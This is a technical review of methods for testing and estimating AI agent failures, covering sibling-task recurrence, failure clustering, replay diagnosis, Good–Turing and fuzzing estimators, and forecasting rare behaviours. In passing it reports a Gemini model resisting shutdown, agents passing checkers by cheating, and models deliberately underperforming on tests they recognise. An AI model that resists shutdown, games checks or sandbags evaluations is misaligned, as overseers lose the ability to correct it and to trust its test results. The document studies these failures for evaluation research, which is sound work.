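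5. The same agent attempts each sibling, and a language model judges whether it made the same error. A wrong total doesn't count, and neither does an attempt to save that fails.

An error counts as recurring in a sibling task if it appears in any of the agent's runs on that task, normally three. When there are at least three sibling tasks, an explanation meets the criterion if the error recurs in at least two thirds of them. ProbeAgent labels the error "task-specific" if it recurs in none of them and "weak" if it recurs in some but fewer than two thirds.

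The trigger is a property of the task, unlike most of the causes that other programs extract from transcripts, so it defines a candidate failure region. The siblings are new tasks inside that region.

### How many explanations recurred

The search produced 239 explanations, and its budget allowed sibling tests for 119 of them.

| Result | Explanations | Share of the 94 with enough siblings |
|---|---|---|
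| Recurred in no sibling | 48 | 51% |
| Recurred in fewer than two thirds | 26 | 28% |
| Recurred in at least two thirds | 20 | 21% |
| Fewer than three siblings | 25 | – |

So only about one in five explanations described an error that reliably recurred. That is a poor record for explanations drawn from single transcripts, but the rest weren't necessarily wrong. A missing file may be the true cause of one failure even if the agent rarely forgets to save files.

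The result also depends on luck. The next table shows the expected results for an error with a fixed chance of appearing in each run, assuming three siblings and three independent runs on each.

| Chance of the error per run | Recurs in no sibling | Weak | Meets the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| 10% | 39% | 43% | 18% |
| 30% | 4% | 23% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 4% | 96% |

The criterion is lenient, because one bad run in three is enough for a sibling to count. An error that the agent makes in 30% of runs would usually pass. An error that it makes in 10% of runs could easily get any of the three verdicts.

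Luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. 51% of the errors recurred in none of their three siblings. If every error were equally likely to recur in a sibling, that rate would predict that only about 10 of the 94 explanations met the criterion. Twenty did, which suggests that some errors are more persistent than others.

Huang and colleagues don't report how often each error returns when the agent repeats the original task, which would be a useful baseline. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough substitute. It took 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks and ran each task three more times. A rerun reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, and 41% of the failures came back in all three reruns. These figures imply that at least 81% came back at least once. If ProbeAgent's failures were equally stable, chance alone would leave at most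 19% of them without a recurrence. The observed figure is 51%, and the difference would come from changing the task.

That comparison is loose because the agents and tasks differ, and some kinds of error are much less stable. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data-science agents, ran each task three times. Of the data-analysis mistakes that appeared at least once, 52% appeared in all three runs, compared with 8% of errors involving tools or the runtime environment. Three siblings are probably too few to dismiss a tool or runtime error.

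### Grouping the failures

ProbeAgent also sorts its failures into modes, including failures it never tested on siblings. It embeds a text that combines each failure's summary, cause, correction and trigger, then subtracts the average embedding to remove the similarity that comes from every text describing an agent failure. It automatically links two failures if their embeddings are very similar. It uses a judge model to check whether less clear pairs among each failure's 15 nearest neighbours show the same error.

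Links alone create chains. If failure A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group even if A and C have nothing in common. ProbeAgent therefore applies a density constraint to every group with more than one member:

(average similarity of all pairs in the group) − (highest similarity between a member and an outsider) ≥ μ

In an invented example, A is a missing CSV file, B is a missing JSON file and C is a file saved under the wrong name. The similarities are 0.7 for A and B, 0.6 for B and C, and 0.1 for A and C. The closest outsider has a similarity of 0.5 to C. The average similarity inside the group is 0.47, so the margin is −0.03 and the group fails at μ = 0.02. The program cuts the weakest link, between B and C, and C becomes a group of one. C is now the closest outsider to A and B, which stay together with a margin of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1.

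Huang and colleagues tested the constraint on 961 failures with μ = 0.05. Removing it reduced the number of groups from 505 to 23, one of which held 650 failures. They also held back a quarter of the failures and had a model assign these to the finished descriptions. The judge then compared each held-back failure with the first member of its assigned group. It agreed with 91.8% of the assignments with the constraint and 78.0% without it. In a second evaluation, the rates were 91.4% and 70.7%.

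The constraint clearly prevents a useless catch-all group. The evidence that 505 is a sensible number of groups is weaker, because this measure favours small groups. A description written for a single failure is very specific, so anything that matches it is likely to resemble that failure. Held-out failures that match no description don't count against the score. The constraint also favours small groups, because it compares an average with a maximum. Each extra member is another chance for a failure outside the group to closely resemble one inside it, even if the whole group shares one error.

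The judge model added little to the grouping. It made 7,449 comparisons in the full method, but a version with one similarity threshold and no judge scored 92.1%.

### What 536 descriptions amount to

The full collection has 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and agent software. At μ = 0.02, these form 565 groups:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| One failure | 361 |
| Several failures, one agent configuration | 177 |
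| Several failures, several configurations | 27 |

The largest group has 15 failures. For 536 groups, ProbeAgent found a description that fitted the members and excluded similar outsiders. The paper counts these as failure-mode descriptions, but at least 332 of them describe a single failure. If a failure mode is an error that several failed runs share, at most 204 groups qualify. Some of those may consist of repeated attempts at one task.

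The total also depends on μ. Raising μ from 0.02 to 0.05 splits the same failures into 659 groups, while agreement on held-out failures barely changes (88.5% and 89.3%). Huang and colleagues chose 0.02 because it produced more groups that span several configurations. That is reasonable, but another developer might want broader groups. The failures that a fixed taxonomy would label "incomplete" are spread over 163 groups, and they probably don't need 163 separate repairs.

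Only 33 of the 565 groups are linked to an explanation that met the recurrence criterion in sibling tests, and 404 are linked to no test. Even the figure of 33 may be too high, because ProbeAgent links a test to every group containing a failure from the environment that prompted the test. A group can therefore be counted as supported because of a test of a different error from the same environment.

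GPT-5.6-sol had nearly every other role. It wrote the tasks, reviewed them, explained the failures, compared pairs, wrote the descriptions and checked them. If it tends to misread a certain kind of transcript, its later checks may repeat the mistake.

The human check is independent of the model but small. Two annotators looked at 30 held-out failures, each shown with its assigned description and a similar description from another group. They accepted 28 and 26 of the assigned descriptions, and each rejected 25 of the alternatives. With 30 failures, the average acceptance rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 74% to 97%, and the rejection rate of 83% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 66% to 93%. This is decent evidence that the descriptions fit the transcripts, but the annotators did not judge whether the described trigger caused the error.

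### Defects in the generated tests

A sibling test is useful only if the sibling is a valid task, so ProbeAgent first checks that each new task's reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. These two controls rejected 349 of 1,451 construction rounds. A separate session of the model then read the remaining tasks and rejected 638 more, so at most a third of the rounds produced a usable task.

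The most common defect was rewarded shortcuts, found in 565 rounds. The execution controls can't detect these shortcuts because neither the reference solution nor an idle agent uses them. In 323 rounds, the checker didn't test the requested outcome at all, and in 51 the environment revealed the solution.

Some defects survived the review. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 environments by hand and found that six had a wrong expected value (one environment) or an ambiguous output format, such as a checker that required spacing not specified in the instructions. A model classified only 1.9% of 940 failures as formatting problems, so most of these ambiguities may be harmless. But 6 out of 20 is a lot for a system whose output depends on the checkers.

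Sibling tasks can also share a defect, such as an unstated formatting rule, and the recurrence test would then misclassify a fault in the tests as a recurring failure of the agent.

### Control tasks without the trigger

ProbeAgent's sibling tests include no matching tasks without the trigger, so they can show that an error is common when the trigger is present, but not that it is less common without it. For example, an agent that often forgets to save files will do so whether the task involves spreadsheets, databases or neither.

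To test the explanation that the agent forgets a required file after a long computation, a developer could write 10 tasks with a long computation and 10 matched tasks that require a file but almost no computation. If the agent omits the file on 8 of the first set and 7 of the second, the computation probably doesn't matter. If it omits the file on 8 of the first set and only 1 of the second, the result supports the explanation (p = 0.005). Three tasks of each kind would be too few, because even omitting the file on all three long-computation tasks and none of the others would give a two-sided p-value of 0.10.

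In this example, the two rates would also show how often the agent fails inside the suspected region and how often it fails on similar tasks outside it, which a failure mode does not show.

The error must be possible in the control tasks. An agent can't forget a file that nobody requested, so a control task with no file request would have an error rate of zero whatever the cause. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that agents sometimes repeated a completed step when a request came with a new work-order number, and almost never did so without one. But without a number there was nothing to book, so the paper treats the low rate as a floor and not as evidence that the number triggered the error.

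*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) tests the effect of a skill, a package of instructions that an agent can load, by comparing runs with and without it while keeping the task, checker, model and starting files the same. It attributes a failure to the skill if the agent passes without it. But a single pair of runs could differ by chance. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) addresses this by repeating each task and using paired tests to study the effects of randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's behaviour.

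Researchers can also edit the original task to remove the suspected cause. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down. The model's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. This supports ambiguous instructions as the cause over a fixed drive for self-preservation, but an explicit order might suppress the behaviour whatever its cause. Removing the ambiguity without adding an order would be a better test.

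### Resuming a failed run from the suspected step

Other methods keep the failed run up to the suspected step, change that step, and let the agent continue. This tests whether the step mattered in that run, while siblings test whether the error appears elsewhere.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, did this for Magentic-One, the team of web and file agents. Their program proposes a faulty step, edits the coordinating agent's plan or instructions there, and resumes the run three times. It counts a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts one as refuted if the agents follow the edit in at least two runs but make little or no progress. Across three sets of tasks, the 234 tests came out as follows:

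| Result | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | 49 | 21% |
| Partially validated (more progress, but no reliable success) | 16 | 7% |
| Refuted | 46 | 20% |
| Inconclusive | 123 | 53% |

Many tests were inconclusive because the agents didn't carry out the edit. In one case, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer could repair three of the inconclusive cases.

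DoVer has no comparison run in which the agent resumes without an edit, so the agent may have recovered by chance in some of the 49 validated hypotheses. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often this happens. They restored 62 failed runs in a simulated back office and let a model replace one action in each. As a placebo, they replayed the agent's original action from the same point. They continued both versions five times and used the difference between their success rates as the score.

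When the researchers replayed the original action at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. At that rate, an edit that did nothing would pass DoVer's two-out-of-three test about 19% of the time, close to the 21% that DoVer validated. Luck probably explains less of DoVer's result than this suggests, because Luan and colleagues found that full reruns of Magentic-One, with a different model, repaired only 9% of failures within three attempts. Knowing for sure would require testing placebo edits on DoVer's own runs.

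Good diagnoses can still score well when compared with a placebo. The highest-scoring model in the ReplayRCA test, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points. At the steps it chose, the original action led to success only about 4.5% of the time. But a repair that works doesn't necessarily identify the original mistake, because a later action can sometimes undo that mistake.

The other replay methods differ in how they account for chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and calls the step causal if any of them leads to success. If each continuation had a 10% chance of succeeding anyway, five tries would mark a harmless step as causal 41% of the time. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) compares the distribution of outcomes with and without the change, but tested the method only on synthetic models with known causes. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) changes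 only the information the model sees at one decision, and keeps an explanation only if the evidence also separates failed runs from successful ones.

The agent that continues the run should be the one that failed. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) chose repairs for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by testing them on either that model or the larger Qwen2.5-14B. On simulated household tasks, repairs chosen with the larger model had a success rate 25 points lower when the small model carried them out. ProbeAgent does run every sibling on the agent that made the original error.

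Developers need to compare restored runs with an uninterrupted run, because copies restored from the same snapshot with the same random seed can match each other and still differ from the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Identically seeded copies matched each other in every state, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final result, but the test used a fixed script instead of a language model, which might have reacted differently to an unexpected tool failure.

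## Estimating what remains unfound

Developers use sibling tasks and replays to test failures they have already seen. These tests don't show how many other failures have yet to appear in any run. The discovery rate would show this, but nobody can calculate it for a real agent. A developer can still use the record of the search to estimate part of what remains unfound.

### When no run has failed

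If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 50 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 6%. After 1,000 it could be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million runs.

The bound applies to the average failure rate over all the tasks tested, so it can miss a small region where the agent fails often. A region adds its share of the tasks times its failure rate to that average. If the agent fails 60% of the time in a region with 1% of the tasks, the region adds 0.6 points, and 1,000 clean runs rule it out. With 0.4% of the tasks, the region would add only 0.24 points, and the same runs would not rule it out. The runs must also be independent. If 50 clean runs are five attempts at each of ten tasks,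 and attempts at the same task always have the same result, n is 10 and the bound is 26%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean result, meaning one with no failures, favours a low failure rate over one twice as high. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A clean result from a test of this size is therefore good evidence about common failures but provides almost none about rare ones.

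Using tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than running more tests. If a procedure made an unsafe model fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10%, a single test without a failure would favour safety by 9 to 1. Getting equally strong evidence from ordinary prompts, at the 0.1% rate, would take about 4,400 prompts. But a procedure that made both models fail 90% of the time would provide no evidence either way. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and a developer would have to measure how often the procedure makes a sound agent fail.

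### Failures of an unseen kind

Most agents do fail, and their developers want to know how many future failures will be of a new kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimator for this sort of problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

share of future failures in unseen modes ≈ (modes seen exactly once) / (failures seen)

Suppose a developer sorts the invented web agent's 200 failures into modes, and 18 failures are the only example of their mode. The estimate is 18/200, so about 9% of future failures will belong to modes that are not on the list. The agent fails on 20% of its runs, so those failures will make up about 1.8% of all runs.

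The estimator works because modes seen once are only slightly easier to find than unseen modes. If a mode accounts for a share s of failures, the chance that n failures miss it and the next one belongs to it is s(1 − s)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n failures is ns(1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second expression by n gives almost exactly the first, however common or rare the mode is.

The estimate is rough because there are so few failures. If nine other modes have exactly two examples each, a standard formula gives a 95% range of about 3% to 15%. Chao1, a related estimator, uses the same counts to estimate that 18² / (2 × 9) = 18 modes remain unseen. This is best read as a minimum, because any number of extremely rare modes could exist without affecting the counts.

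### Species counts in software fuzzing

Ecologists use these estimators to judge how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies them to fuzzing, which may run for days without finding a crash. The "species" are the paths that inputs take through the software's code. If no input has crashed the software, any future crash must follow an unseen path. The probability that the next input takes a new path is therefore an upper bound on the probability that it crashes the software.

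Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library for a week:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The counts imply an estimated total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392, so after a day it had found at most about 94% of the paths, not the estimated 98%. The error is small for deciding when to stop a fuzzer, but it is dangerous because it makes the search look more complete than it is.

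### When the search adapts

Both the 3/n bound and the Good–Turing estimate assume that every test comes from the same distribution. AFL breaks this assumption because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new paths, so the chance of reaching a particular error rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who trusts them may end a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

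One proposed remedy is to wait until the number of paths seen once equals the number seen twice, when feedback should matter less. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) propose testing this idea by comparing fuzzers with and without feedback. They note that the bias might also level off or grow again during a campaign.

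Agents pose a further problem because an adaptive search doesn't choose tasks in the proportions that users do. A search that concentrates on hard tasks may overstate their share of failures and miss failures on easy tasks. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent passed a difficult task but failed an easier one, and their plots show that a simulator search can keep finding failures while missing a whole region. The safest approach is probably to set aside a random sample of ordinary tasks and apply the estimators only to that sample.

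### When one run contains several new errors

The Good–Turing estimate can also be much too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input enters a long, unexplored branch of a program. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability.

They instead count the inputs that contain at least one such element. In the example, 3 of the 100 inputs qualify, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this version's median error was a fifth of the original's. The same correction matters for agents because failed runs, such as Magentic-One's, often contain several errors. A developer who counted each error separately could mistake one unusual run for a dozen signs of undiscovered failure modes.

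### How the grouping changes the estimate

Finer grouping also raises the estimate, because it leaves more failures in a group of their own. In ProbeAgent's main grouping, 361 of 1,244 failures are alone in their group, so the estimate is 29%. Without the density constraint, 961 failures form 23 groups, so at most 22 failures can be alone and the estimate is at most 2.3%.

Most of that difference comes from what the program counts as the same kind of failure. Neither figure predicts failures in ordinary use, because ProbeAgent builds its tests from tasks the agent has already failed. The estimate is more useful for tracking progress. If a developer sets the grouping rule in advance and the figure falls from 29% to 10% as failures from ordinary use accumulate, the list of modes is becoming more complete by that rule.

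### The smallest region a search can find

Good–Turing estimates what the runs have not yet produced, but a search can also miss a region whose failures are already in the log. A region that holds 1% of 1,000 runs has about 10 members. In a search of up to four conditions on 20 attributes, the Bonferroni threshold is 6 × 10⁻⁷. If the overall failure rate is 20%, all 10 runs would have to fail for the region to pass that threshold. If the agent fails 60% of the time in that region, all 10 would fail in only 0.6% of logs.

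The table shows how many members such a region needs for an 80% chance of passing the correction.

| Failure rate in the region | Members needed | Log size if the region holds 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 | 1,400 |
| 60% | About 45 | 4,500 |
| 40% | About 160 | 16,000 |

Small regions can together contain most of an agent's failures. Suppose that the web agent has 20 regions, each with 10 runs and a failure rate of 60%. They would contain about 120 of its 200 failures, but the search would have roughly an 89% chance of reporting none of these regions, in which case the developer would wrongly conclude that the failures are scattered.

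Regions go unconfirmed as much because the search tests many groups as because the regions are small. If a developer names one group in advance and runs 10 new tasks from it, 5 failures are enough for significance at the 5% level, and a region with a 60% failure rate reaches that 83% of the time. A developer who picks a group from reading transcripts or knowing the product can therefore find regions that an exhaustive search of the log can't confirm.

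### Why no fast method is guaranteed to find every region

More data doesn't remove the computing problem. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) studies how to check whether a classifier treats any subgroup unfairly. In its example, the classifier approves only black men and white women. It approves 50% of men, women, black people and white people, but no black women. Checking one attribute at a time would miss this, and a beam search could too.

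They define a violation as a group for which

(share of people in the group) × |overall rate − rate in the group| ≥ γ

where γ is a chosen threshold. For failure rates, the left side is the quality function with a = 1, ignoring the sign of the gap. Searching for such groups is therefore the same task as searching for failure regions by their excess failures.

Kearns and colleagues proved that this task is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning. That means finding a rule, from a given class of rules, that predicts labels slightly better than guessing, even though no rule in the class may be perfect. The link is easiest to see when half of all runs fail. The rule "runs in this group fail and all others succeed" is then right with probability

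1/2 + 2 × (share of runs in the group) × (failure rate in the group − 1/2)

Finding a group with an excess of failures is therefore equivalent to finding a rule that beats guessing. Computer scientists believe this learning problem is hard in the worst case, even for conjunctions and linear thresholds. If so, no algorithm can guarantee finding every large violation in time that grows manageably with the number of attributes.

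Practical searches are often still possible despite this result. With 20 attributes and at most four conditions per group, a computer can check every group. The equivalence also holds for each dataset separately, so if an ordinary learning method can find predictive rules in a particular log, it can find the failure regions there too. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression in this way to search groups defined by 18 attributes in real crime data. If such a method finds nothing, that doesn't guarantee there is no failure region, because the method may have missed it.

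*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) shows that deciding whether an unfair group exists remains hard even when every attribute follows a bell curve and a single flat boundary separates each group from the rest. This result relies on a standard assumption from cryptography. The paper also gives an efficient method for boundaries that pass through the centre of the data, but every such group contains half of the population, so the method offers no guarantee for small regions.

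### Forecasting rare behaviours at deployment

A developer may already know which behaviour to worry about and want to know whether it will appear among millions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer to that query will show the behaviour. A query that produced a safe answer once might still produce a dangerous one if repeated a thousand times.

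The method works in four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries.

In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 at 10,000 queries and 1.69 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then trigger the behaviour about 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the riskiest query in the test set.

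Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

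The forecasts were better at predicting how common high-risk queries would be, meaning queries whose probability of triggering the behaviour exceeds a chosen threshold. The average error was a factor of six or seven, even though such queries were too rare to measure reliably with the test set. The simpler method was wrong by a factor of at least 2,000.

These results don't transfer directly to agents. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific output, which researchers can calculate from a language model without generating any text. A developer can't calculate an agent's probability of failure this way and would have to run each task many times. When the researchers used repeated sampling, they generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, and that many agent runs would cost far more. Their tests of power-seeking and self-preservation used only multiple-choice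 questions.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries and assumed that deployment queries would resemble the test queries. They also require the developer to name the behaviour first, so they can't estimate how many unknown failure modes remain.

### Failures the checker doesn't label

All these calculations start from failure labels. If a checker confirms that a flight reservation exists but doesn't check the customer's other bookings, a run that makes the reservation but wrongly cancels another booking will count as a success. A whole failure mode can therefore go uncounted, and the Good–Turing estimate won't reflect it no matter how many runs the developer adds.

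The definition of failure can also change the predicted total. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of failures at deployment by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. It does this for three definitions of failure: harmful answers alone, those plus other answers that should have been refusals, and all of these plus gibberish.

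The clearest evidence of unlabelled failures in agents comes from NIST's transcript searches, which found runs that had passed by cheating. A developer can estimate how common such failures are by having people review a random sample of successful runs. If they review 100 of the web agent's 800 successes and find nothing wrong, up to about 3% of the successes, or about two dozen runs, could still be hidden failures, on top of the 200 known ones.

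### Agents that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. A model could instead behave more carefully, and the 3/n bound would then describe its failure rate only under test conditions.

Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. If a model follows one policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, 10,000 runs without a failure are evidence only about that policy. Kaur argues that combining different kinds of test doesn't help either, because the same policy produces all their results.

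Transcripts from real use are better evidence, provided the agent can't tell which ones people will review. The 3/n bound then applies to a random sample of those transcripts, but only for failures the reviewers can recognise.
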